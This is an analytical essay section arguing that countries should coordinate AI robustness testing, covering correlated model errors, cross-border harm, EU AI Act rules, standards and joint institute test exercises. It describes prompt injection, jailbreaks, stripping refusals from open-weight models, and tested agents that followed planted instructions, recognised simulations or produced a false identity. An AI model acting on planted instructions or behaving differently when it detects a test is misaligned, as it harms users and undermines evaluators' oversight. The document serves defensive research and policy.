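A government could accept that robustness failures are safety failures and still treat testing as a domestic matter. The second half of the argument adds four premises to show why that would not be enough:

5. A few models serve many countries, so one weakness appears in many places at once.
6. Harm from a manipulated or unprotected model crosses borders.
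7. Whoever pays for testing gets only part of the benefit, so too little testing gets done.
8. Rivals can share test methods at little competitive cost.

The conclusion is that countries should coordinate their evaluation of robustness, which does not require them to work jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that pursue common goals separately, and "collaboration" for joint work. By this definition, two countries are coordinating if they test models in the same way, each in its own laboratory.

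### Premise 5: one weakness in many places

Suppose that ten services in ten countries each rely on a language model, and each fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures per day is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether the services use ten models or one. But the chance that all ten fail on the same day differs enormously:

independent failures: 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

one shared cause: up to 0.01 = 10⁻²

The second figure is an upper limit because each service adds its own instructions and filters, which may stop a failure that gets through elsewhere. But even if a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each service's failures, all ten still fail together on about one day in 1,000.

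Sharing a model also makes trouble-free days more common: nothing fails on 99% of days with one shared cause, compared with about 90% if failures are independent. Whether sharing is worse overall depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to that number, sharing makes no difference to the expected harm. But harm can grow faster, because a hospital whose system fails can send patients elsewhere unless every other hospital has the same problem. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected daily harm is 0.109 for independent failures and 1 for a shared cause, about nine times as much.

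These figures describe accidents, but an attacker who finds an input that works on the shared model can use it on all ten services on the same day.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), only well-funded organisations can afford to build leading models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and have the same security weaknesses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses, to a part that manufacturers put into many cars or aircraft.

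A shared model can still be the better choice. If the ten separate models each failed on 3% of days, the expected number of failures a day would be 0.3 instead of 0.1. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) calls foundation models a single point of failure, but adds that models adapted from them may inherit their robustness. A developer that runs the shared model on its own computers can also repair it for everyone at once. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that when people build on open-weight copies, nobody can ensure that they adopt a repair.

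Economists have studied a similar problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but makes them much worse after an unexpected shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), show that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. If all employers use an algorithm that looks like the best choice for each of them, society can be worse off than if they had relied on less accurate but independent judgements. However, diversity need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

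### How often models fail together

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so the more than 2,000 models on one public leaderboard may be less diverse than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

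Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs, so buying from several leading suppliers may give less protection than a buyer expects. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

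Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model and it ranked applicants identically each time, 75% would get none. Some of these rejections may be correct, since the models could all be ranking unsuitable applicants low.

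*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Overlapping training data is one possible reason. Some outcomes may also have been in the training data, which would make the models' answers similar without showing that they forecast in similar ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people, but its results for sharing a foundation model were mixed.

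Models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. One of Kim's co-authors, Nikhil Garg, later helped to make this objection. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, start from a common formula for how often two independent models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ should agree that an answer is right or wrong:

expected agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

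If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of questions. If instead both always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance on every hard one, they will agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra eight points come entirely from differences in the difficulty of the questions, although they look like monoculture.

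In the data that Kim and colleagues had used, Jo and colleagues found that much of the excess agreement disappeared when they allowed for question difficulty, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated, but a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. These two experiments alone could not show which explanation was right.

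The ten services can fail together through either a shared flaw or an input that is hard for every model, so this dispute makes little difference to whether they do. It does affect the remedy, because switching to different models helps only with the shared flaw.

All these studies measure ordinary errors in tests and simulations, and none documents an event in which one flaw in a model disabled services in many countries. For attacks, the most direct evidence is that an attack on one model often works on another. The altered version of Cline shows how one compromised supplier can reach many machines, although it spread through a software release, not a shared model. Premise 5 is therefore well supported as a claim about shared weaknesses, but it is unknown how often these lead to large simultaneous failures.

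### Premise 6: harm that crosses borders

An attacker can use a chatbot in another country or send a malicious email to an AI agent there. An attacker can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and pass it on, and no government can recall the copies. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 to agree on research priorities estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A country that regulates only its own developers may therefore gain little time before someone abroad releases a similar model without effective safeguards.

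But many robustness failures stay within one country. If a benefits office uses a model that misreads a local dialect, the people harmed and the officials who can fix the problem live in the same country. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food mostly began at a local or national level. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, led first to reforms in the United States and only later contributed to international standards.

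The scientists in Singapore also said distant failures matter because a few prominent incidents anywhere can make people everywhere wary of a technology. This is plausible, but it matters mainly to companies and governments that want people to adopt AI. Harm that crosses borders, such as malware, stolen data or help with a biological weapon, is a stronger reason to accept premise 6.

### Premise 7: who pays for testing

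Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. A stable climate is an example. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good, because a fish caught by one country is no longer available to others. A satellite network isn't one either, because its owner can exclude people who don't pay.

Public goods tempt people to let others pay. Suppose a new method of testing would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten countries. With *b* for the benefit to each country, *c* for the cost and *n* for the number of countries,

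worth developing together if *n* × *b* > *c*

worth paying for alone if *b* > *c*

The method would bring $30 million in benefits, but any country that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. If each waits for another to pay, nobody develops it. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same of companies, which bear the cost of safety measures but cannot gain all the benefits. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the market's tendency towards a few large suppliers increases the risks of shared models, and concludes that market forces alone cannot deal with these risks adequately.

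Some testing will happen anyway. If the method were worth $12 million to one leading country, that country would pay for it and the others would benefit for free. Developers also have private reasons to test their products, such as keeping customers. This is one reason OpenAI uses so much computing power to attack its own models. The market is likely to neglect tests that mostly benefit others, such as tests in languages with few paying users.

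A company can keep a test secret or sell it, so a test is not always a public good. Blomquist and colleagues therefore distinguish the public good, a world with safer AI, from the tools that help provide it. A published set of attacks can also become less useful as a test, because developers may train their models to resist only those attacks.

The best way to organise the work depends on how individual efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three possibilities, which can be written with *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the countries' efforts:

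aggregate effort = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

weakest link = the smallest of *x*₁ to *x*ₙ

best shot = the largest of *x*₁ to *x*ₙ

If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the result is 16 when their efforts add up (an aggregate effort), 2 when the smallest effort decides the outcome (a weakest link), and 9 when the largest does (a best shot). A shared collection of known attacks is an aggregate effort, because every contribution adds to it. Keeping a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, because a single careless release is enough to defeat everyone else's precautions. A better method of proving robustness is a best shot, because it has to be invented only once. A few rich countries could pool their money for a best shot without waiting for a treaty, but for a weakest-link problem their money may do more good in the country that has done least.

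### Premise 8: what rivals can share

The best-known case for sharing comes from a series of meetings in Singapore. The first, in April 2025, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of technical problems for researchers. A new edition appeared in July 2026, after a second meeting on 18 and 19 May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei and of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. The organisers based their draft on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent it to all participants, and revised it in several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement.

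The argument for cooperation is that companies and countries compete over AI but have "areas of mutual interest". The 2025 edition defined these as research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. The 2026 edition describes them more cautiously, as things on which developers can collaborate with minimal risk to themselves. It compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share because no aircraft maker gains when people become afraid to fly. Its examples include ways to verify claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, some evaluations, and filters that remove text about biological weapons from training data. It excludes sensitive intellectual property.

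The process shows that experts from rival companies and countries can agree on what needs research, but it is much weaker evidence that their employers and governments will share the results. The document was meant to record agreement, so it contains little about where the participants disagreed, and it excludes policy by design.

Both editions rely on Bucknall and colleagues for the claim that rivals can cooperate on some evaluations. However, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared procedures or the verification of claims. They ask whether cooperation could advance AI in general, help a rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm. Applied to robustness testing, their analysis suggests the following:

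| What countries might share | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Procedures for testing and reporting | Little technical risk, but states may push for rules that favour their own industries |
| Software for running tests | A partner could hide a backdoor in the code |
| Ways to test filters and monitors | Lower than for direct tests of a model's abilities |
| Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking | They may reveal secrets, show how to get the best performance out of a model, or give a rival a target to aim for |
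| Access to each other's models for joint tests | A partner could tamper with the models or the test equipment |

Rivals have shared sensitive technology when it served their interests. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed. Similarly, countries could agree on how to attack a model and what to report without handing over the model.

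Premise 8 is therefore convincing for procedures, definitions and much of the software, but not for every attack or every result.

### Objections to coordination

Publishing test results can help attackers, since criminals can use a jailbreak the day it appears. Testers can reduce this danger by giving the developer time to repair the model and publishing only success rates and methods. That works less well for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. It also works less well if an attack succeeds on other companies' models, because testers would have to warn several developers privately, possibly in rival countries. If they don't, an attacker may find the same weakness while the other developers remain unaware of it. A partner could also hide a backdoor in shared test software. It would make sense to develop that software in the open and pay people who find faults in it, as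 Bucknall and colleagues suggest for tools that verify claims about AI systems.

Safety research and capability research also overlap, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and a state may not want its rival's military drones to become harder to fool. They answer that some work can credibly be kept separate, including testing procedures, monitoring tools and incident response plans. The weak relation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks supports this for jailbreak tests, because a rival could use them to fix its model's refusals without making the model much more capable. The answer is less convincing for new training methods that improve both safety and capability.

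Calling AI safety a common good can blur the responsibility of leading developers. A company might present the testing of its own product as a task for the international community. To avoid this, Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from local and national rules, so that it stays clear who must do what. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* argues that developers have a greater duty of care when many others build on their models. Governments can pay for common tools and still require each developer to use them at its own expense and take responsibility for its own faulty models.

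Countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere may have little say. A meeting of thirteen countries is broad by the standards of AI research, but it leaves out most of the world. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to climate negotiations, in which poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Those talks led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but have different duties. A similar arrangement for AI could have the countries that build leading models pay for most of the testing and help other countries do their own. This would help those countries test models but would not necessarily give them power over the companies whose models they use, so it only partly answers the objection.

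Languages and uses also differ, so local testing may matter more than anything countries do together. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in Yoruba, and a test written for American banks may be useless to a clinic in Nepal. These differences are a strong reason not to rely on tests from a few rich countries. They are also a reason to cooperate, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, because no single country has the knowledge of languages and cultures needed to test a model that people use everywhere. Yoruba speakers can write the attacks and judge the answers, and a common procedure makes their results comparable with those from elsewhere.

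### Shared methods or one worldwide standard

A shared method specifies how testers count attempts, who judges the answers, which settings they record and how they report uncertainty. A standard in the stricter sense also sets the result a model must achieve. The case for shared methods is much stronger than the case for shared standards. Without shared methods, one country might report successes per attempt and another successes per request, and the same model would look much safer in the first country. Shared methods also let a small country use another's results and spend its own money on testing what nobody else has tested.

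A single pass mark would require countries to agree on how much harm is acceptable and how many harmless requests a model may refuse to prevent it. The right answer differs between a spam filter and a medical assistant, and perhaps between countries. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests, although they think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

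The best argument for a worldwide standard is that if one country allows releases that all others forbid, developers may move there, and the models will reach everyone anyway. This justifies a common minimum standard for a few severe dangers, such as open-weight models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not a single standard for all uses of AI.

Scientists from China and the West issued a statement on AI safety when they met in Venice in 2024. According to Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they accept that national rules may vary but ask states to make them comparable and recognise one another's. They also call for an international body that would ensure a minimum set of safety measures and could later set standards, which countries might enforce by restricting access to their markets. Governments could adopt comparable testing and mutual recognition without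 agreeing to such a body.

A worldwide test could also create a monoculture of its own. Suppose any one test has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. If ten countries rely on the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it. If just two of them use independent tests, the chance that both miss it is 4%. Countries would therefore benefit from agreeing on how to run tests and report results while keeping some of their attacks different.

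## How laws, standards and joint tests treat robustness

The European Union has made robustness a legal requirement for certain AI systems, and the EU and nine countries belong to a network whose institutes have tested models together. Standards bodies and several governments have also published guidance. These efforts cover different kinds of interference, and most are not legally binding.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

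*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act of 2024 as a product-safety law that demands more of riskier systems. The Act is mainly about "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade pupils, select job applicants or support medical decisions. Before such a system goes on sale in the EU, its provider (roughly, the company that developed it) must show that the system meets a list of requirements, including those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

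Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. To protect against attacks, systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Software that reads medical scans, for example, needs protection from sabotage as well as from errors caused by an unfamiliar make of scanner.

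Providers' duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and school grading, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

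### An "appropriate level" without a number

Tamponi and colleagues complain that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds, so providers have little idea what they must demonstrate. According to the Act itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still missing. This gap matters more because providers can assess most of the listed uses without an outside examiner.

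Article 15 names several kinds of attack but does not specify how strong the attacks should be or which test results count. A company that sells face recognition could test it against changes of 1 in each colour value, changes of 8, or patterned glasses, and get a very different result each time.

The usual view is that the right robustness test depends on how a system is used, as Freiesleben and Grote argue about robustness in general. Tamponi and colleagues agree, and add that the right test also depends on the system's data and the type of model. Software that analyzes CT scans must work across different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, which don't affect a program that analyzes text.

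Even the choice of metric depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues mention a filter that selects videos for children. Two common measures of its performance are

precision = harmless videos shown ÷ all videos shown

recall = harmless videos shown ÷ all harmless videos

Suppose two filters each have to choose from 900 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones:

| | Harmless videos shown | Harmful videos shown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
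|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 800 | 1 | 89.9% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| Lenient filter | 890 | 40 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 98.9% |

A law that required 95% accuracy could approve a filter that shows children 40 harmful videos and reject one that shows them only one. A shop may accept many false alerts from a system that detects shoplifters in order to catch most thieves, so recall may matter more than precision for such a system.

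This is a good argument against writing one number into the law, but leaving the number out also lets providers choose a test that their system will pass, and developers of defences have often overestimated their own work. A sensible compromise would let the numbers vary but require every provider to state the intended behaviour, the class of changes and the tolerated loss. The Act's transparency rules partly do this by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. If that statement is specific enough, a hospital could check it against its own scanners and patients.

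### The standards meant to fill the gap

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Whoever writes the robustness standard will therefore largely decide what level of robustness is "appropriate".

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting these standards at the Commission's request, and delays in their work were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission asked them to account for different sectors and uses, and to offer providers at least a range of technical options. In late 2025 Tamponi and colleagues judged that the planned standards were still too general to do this.

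The best-known international documents on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, a technical report that the EU has adopted, surveys assessment methods and lists performance measures, including precision and recall, but sets no minimum scores. Part 2 covers formal methods, the kind of proof that works for small networks. Part 3 is still in preparation, and Tamponi and colleagues expect it to add tests and metrics.

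The series helps an engineer choose between a statistical test and a proof, but it does not say which changes a hiring system should withstand. It covers only neural networks, so it leaves out the decision trees that some organisations use to sort applications. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, as the "no free lunch" theorems suggest, so a provider who took the definition literally could never comply. Copyright also restricts access to the text, and researchers often use other definitions.

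Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. A general standard would set principles and define terms, and others would identify risks in particular fields, such as healthcare. A public repository would hold benchmarks and recommended methods, and providers could propose new ones as technology changes.

A repository of tests would keep up with new attacks better than a fixed document. Later attacks broke many defences that had passed their developers' own tests, and those defences would still pass a standard that prescribed the earlier attacks. But companies benefit from easy tests, so somebody independent would have to decide which of their proposed tests to accept and when to retire old ones.

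The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The categories include evasion (the use of adversarial examples), poisoning and attacks on privacy, as well as jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection for generative models. The taxonomy is most useful as a shared vocabulary and a checklist. A developer who has tested only altered images can see that poisoning remains untested, and two laboratories can check that they mean the same thing by "prompt injection". It doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make or what success rate is acceptable, and it doesn't cover accidental disturbances such as fog or typing errors.

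NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Based on its earlier work on hijacked agents, the centre warned that testers must keep adapting their attacks to new systems. Both this warning and the broken defences for image classifiers count against any standard with a fixed list of attacks.

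### Large general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not finished systems. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The postponement for high-risk systems does not affect them.

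Like Article 15, Article 55 does not specify a number of attempts, a budget for the attackers or an acceptable success rate. A developer can say it has done adversarial testing whether it spent an afternoon or months on it, although the results would mean very different things. The Commission will have to judge whether a test was good enough.

The two articles leave some serious failures uncovered. Sorting email is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 does not apply to Maria's assistant. Article 55 may apply to the model behind it, but that article requires the developer to look for large-scale risks, and one stolen contract is not such a risk. Data-protection and product-security laws may still apply to the theft. But the AI Act does little to make an ordinary office assistant resist prompt injection, the attack its users are most likely to meet.

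Article 55 is also weak on open-weight models. Its duty to protect a model from cyberattack guards against theft of the parameters, which no longer matters once the developer has published them. The main protection left is adversarial testing before release, which is of little use unless the testers also try to retrain the model.

### Guidance in China and Singapore

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes a framework for governing AI safety. The first version, from 2024, listed poor robustness, tampering, adversarial attacks and poisoned training data among the technical risks of AI. Version 2.0 recommends classifying systems by how critical their setting is, how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. Classifying systems by setting resembles the EU's approach. Considering how widely people use a system is valuable because one with millions of users may need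 stricter testing even if each failure does little harm.

The framework is guidance, not law, but Chinese bodies have begun to address the safety of agents specifically. TC260 is drafting a basic specification for agent safety that covers how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned of weaknesses in OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed on people's computers. CAICT, a state research academy, then launched a project to test open-source applications by attacking them.

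Singapore has a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, and to keep checking after release that it works as expected and that changes in the model or its surroundings have not affected it. The continued checks address slow, unintended change, which a test of attacks would miss. The government's technology agency has a separate framework that bases controls on what an agent can do. Under it, an agent that can make payments would need more controls than one that only reads documents, even if both run on the same model.

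### Adversarial resilience for agents

The scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities also set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is adversarial resilience, which means that an agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks that exploit its abilities. An agent that followed a planted instruction would do badly at withstanding attacks, but could still do well at detection and recovery if its operator noticed within a minute and could reverse its actions.

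The principle divides the work between several parties. The model's developer tests the model by attacking it before release. Whoever builds an agent from the model tests the agent in the same way, and keeps doing so as its abilities change. The organisation using the agent tests its own connections to tools and suppliers, for instance by simulating a hijacked tool. Cloud companies provide automatic scanning for weaknesses, and all these parties share information about threats.

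Cline's case shows why this division is useful. Anthropic could have tested how well Claude ignores instructions in problem reports, but only Cline could have found that its job for sorting those reports shared storage with the job that published new versions. Article 15, by contrast, places the duty mainly on one provider, which may not know what its customers will connect to the system.

The principle also covers attackers and victims that older tests ignore. Agents can attack other agents, and an attacker may target the person who supervises an agent, for example by wearing them down with requests for approval. But the principle is voluntary and includes no measure of success. Some of the ten principles rest on established practice, while others, especially those for groups of agents, are still being researched.

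### The network's joint tests

Government institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

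Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. All the members except the United States took part in two larger exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first of the 2025 exercises, which tested chat models, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which tested agents.

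| | Chat models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| First results | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Languages | English and nine others | English and eight others |
| Size of the test | 699 prompts in English, not all of them translated into every language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | about 46% and 23% |
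| Disagreement between people and automated judges | up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

### Chat models in ten languages

Singapore's institute tested the chat models with requests related to violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as 251 attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan and the United Kingdom as joint leaders. Native speakers checked the translations and judged the answers.

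Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The gap appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little text online. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Resistance to jailbreaks was weakest overall. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

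The jailbreak scores may understate how well a finished product would resist attacks. The testers put the operator's instructions and the attack into one message, so the models had no markers to tell the two apart.

Translation also caused difficulties. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer tested anything. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had already expired in Canada. A tester who only translated the prompt would have marked a helpful answer as a failure. This supports the case for sharing a test procedure but leaving the content to people with local knowledge.

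### Agents that leak or defraud

The agents had simulated tools, such as email and file readers, and three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In the second, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. In the third, which concerned only leaks of private information, the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as a request to email someone when two contacts had the same name.

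An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to operate the tools in a vague task. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The larger model's average pass rate of 46% therefore does not mean that it behaved dangerously in the other 54% of tasks.

A single average also hides large differences between threats. In English, the larger model passed 34% of the privacy tasks in which the user was malicious, but 84% of those with a planted instruction. France's institute recommended reporting each type of task separately. The 84% may overstate the model's robustness, because agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary text, which suggests that the attacks were not very realistic.

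The results in Farsi show how a model can seem safer because it is less capable. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers doubted that it had better judgement in Farsi. They noticed many more failed tool calls, and suspected that the model was worse at following the attacker's Farsi instructions. If they are right, the model will become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

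Small differences between languages mean little here, because each combination of model and language had only 156 tasks and one run. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 ÷ 156) ≈ 11 points

which is more than the gap of 9.7. Both languages used the same tasks, so a comparison task by task could be more precise. Agents also sometimes recognised the simulation. In English, the testers noticed at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller. One agent produced a false identity and an official application while remarking that such simulations call for responsible use.

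### When people and automated judges disagree

In both exercises, people checked the verdicts of language models acting as judges. For the chat models, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The judge's typical mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user.

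Automated judges and people disagreed more about agents, where the judge had to follow a whole series of actions. Disagreement reached 41% at worst, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The judges classified as harmless a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. They also tended to pass agents that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Automated judges were usually more lenient than people, so relying on them alone would make most agents look safer than they are. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people, so no single correction would work for every language.

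Human annotators made mistakes too. They sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, or disagreed about whether an agent may send medical data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Part of the measured disagreement is therefore about what counts as safe, and a better judge model would not remove it.

### Testing the tests

The exercise on agents also had a cybersecurity part, run by the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). It measured how well two open models could solve hacking puzzles, so it tested their abilities rather than their robustness. It is mainly useful for showing which settings change a result.

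Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce per puzzle, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly increased its success. Repeating each puzzle reduced the uncertainty up to about five attempts, and further attempts helped little. A higher temperature setting lowered one model's success rate, but Seah and colleagues name one model in their analysis and a different one in their summary. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These faults may have caused some of the failures, in which case the test would understate a dangerous ability.

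### Who runs the joint tests

The joint tests are the clearest evidence that governments can share procedures, as the scientists in Singapore hoped. But Adan and colleagues point out that a country can take part without being able to test a model independently. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the test of agents, yet there is no record that it ran a model itself. Singapore's institute ran the tasks, and the scoring used Singapore's methods.

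The automated judges for agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya had little control over the judges, so the people best able to notice the errors had little or no power to correct them. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. They also found that Canada, a rich country, had a role much like Kenya's, and public documents do not show whether either country chose its role. They propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead in at least one part of the test. This would cost more but reduce the risk that all members share one institute's blind spots.

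The latest published results from a joint exercise are from July 2025. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued its first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The document may help institutes produce comparable results. The joint exercises have not served as checks before release. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public when the network tested them, and the main aim of both exercises was to improve methods.

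In the table comparing the laws, standards and tests, "adversarial input" means altered images and similar data, and "manipulation by text" includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. Poisoning and tampering appear in the law and in several sets of guidance, but neither of the larger joint exercises tested them.

| | Ordinary disturbance | Adversarial input | Poisoning | Tampering | Manipulation by text |
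|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding from the same dates | Binding from the same dates | Binding from the same dates, against outsiders | Binding from the same dates, though not named |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Left out | Binding: providers must test for systemic risks | Not named | Binding: providers must protect the model from intruders | Binding: providers must test for systemic risks |
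| ISO/IEC 24029 (neural networks) | Advice | Advice | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Left out | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| China's TC260 framework | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice; specification for agents in preparation |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Advice on gradual change | General advice | General advice | General advice | Advice on limiting access |
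| Adversarial-resilience principle for agents | Left to other principles | Advice | Advice, mainly on tools and suppliers | Advice, mainly on tools and suppliers | Advice |
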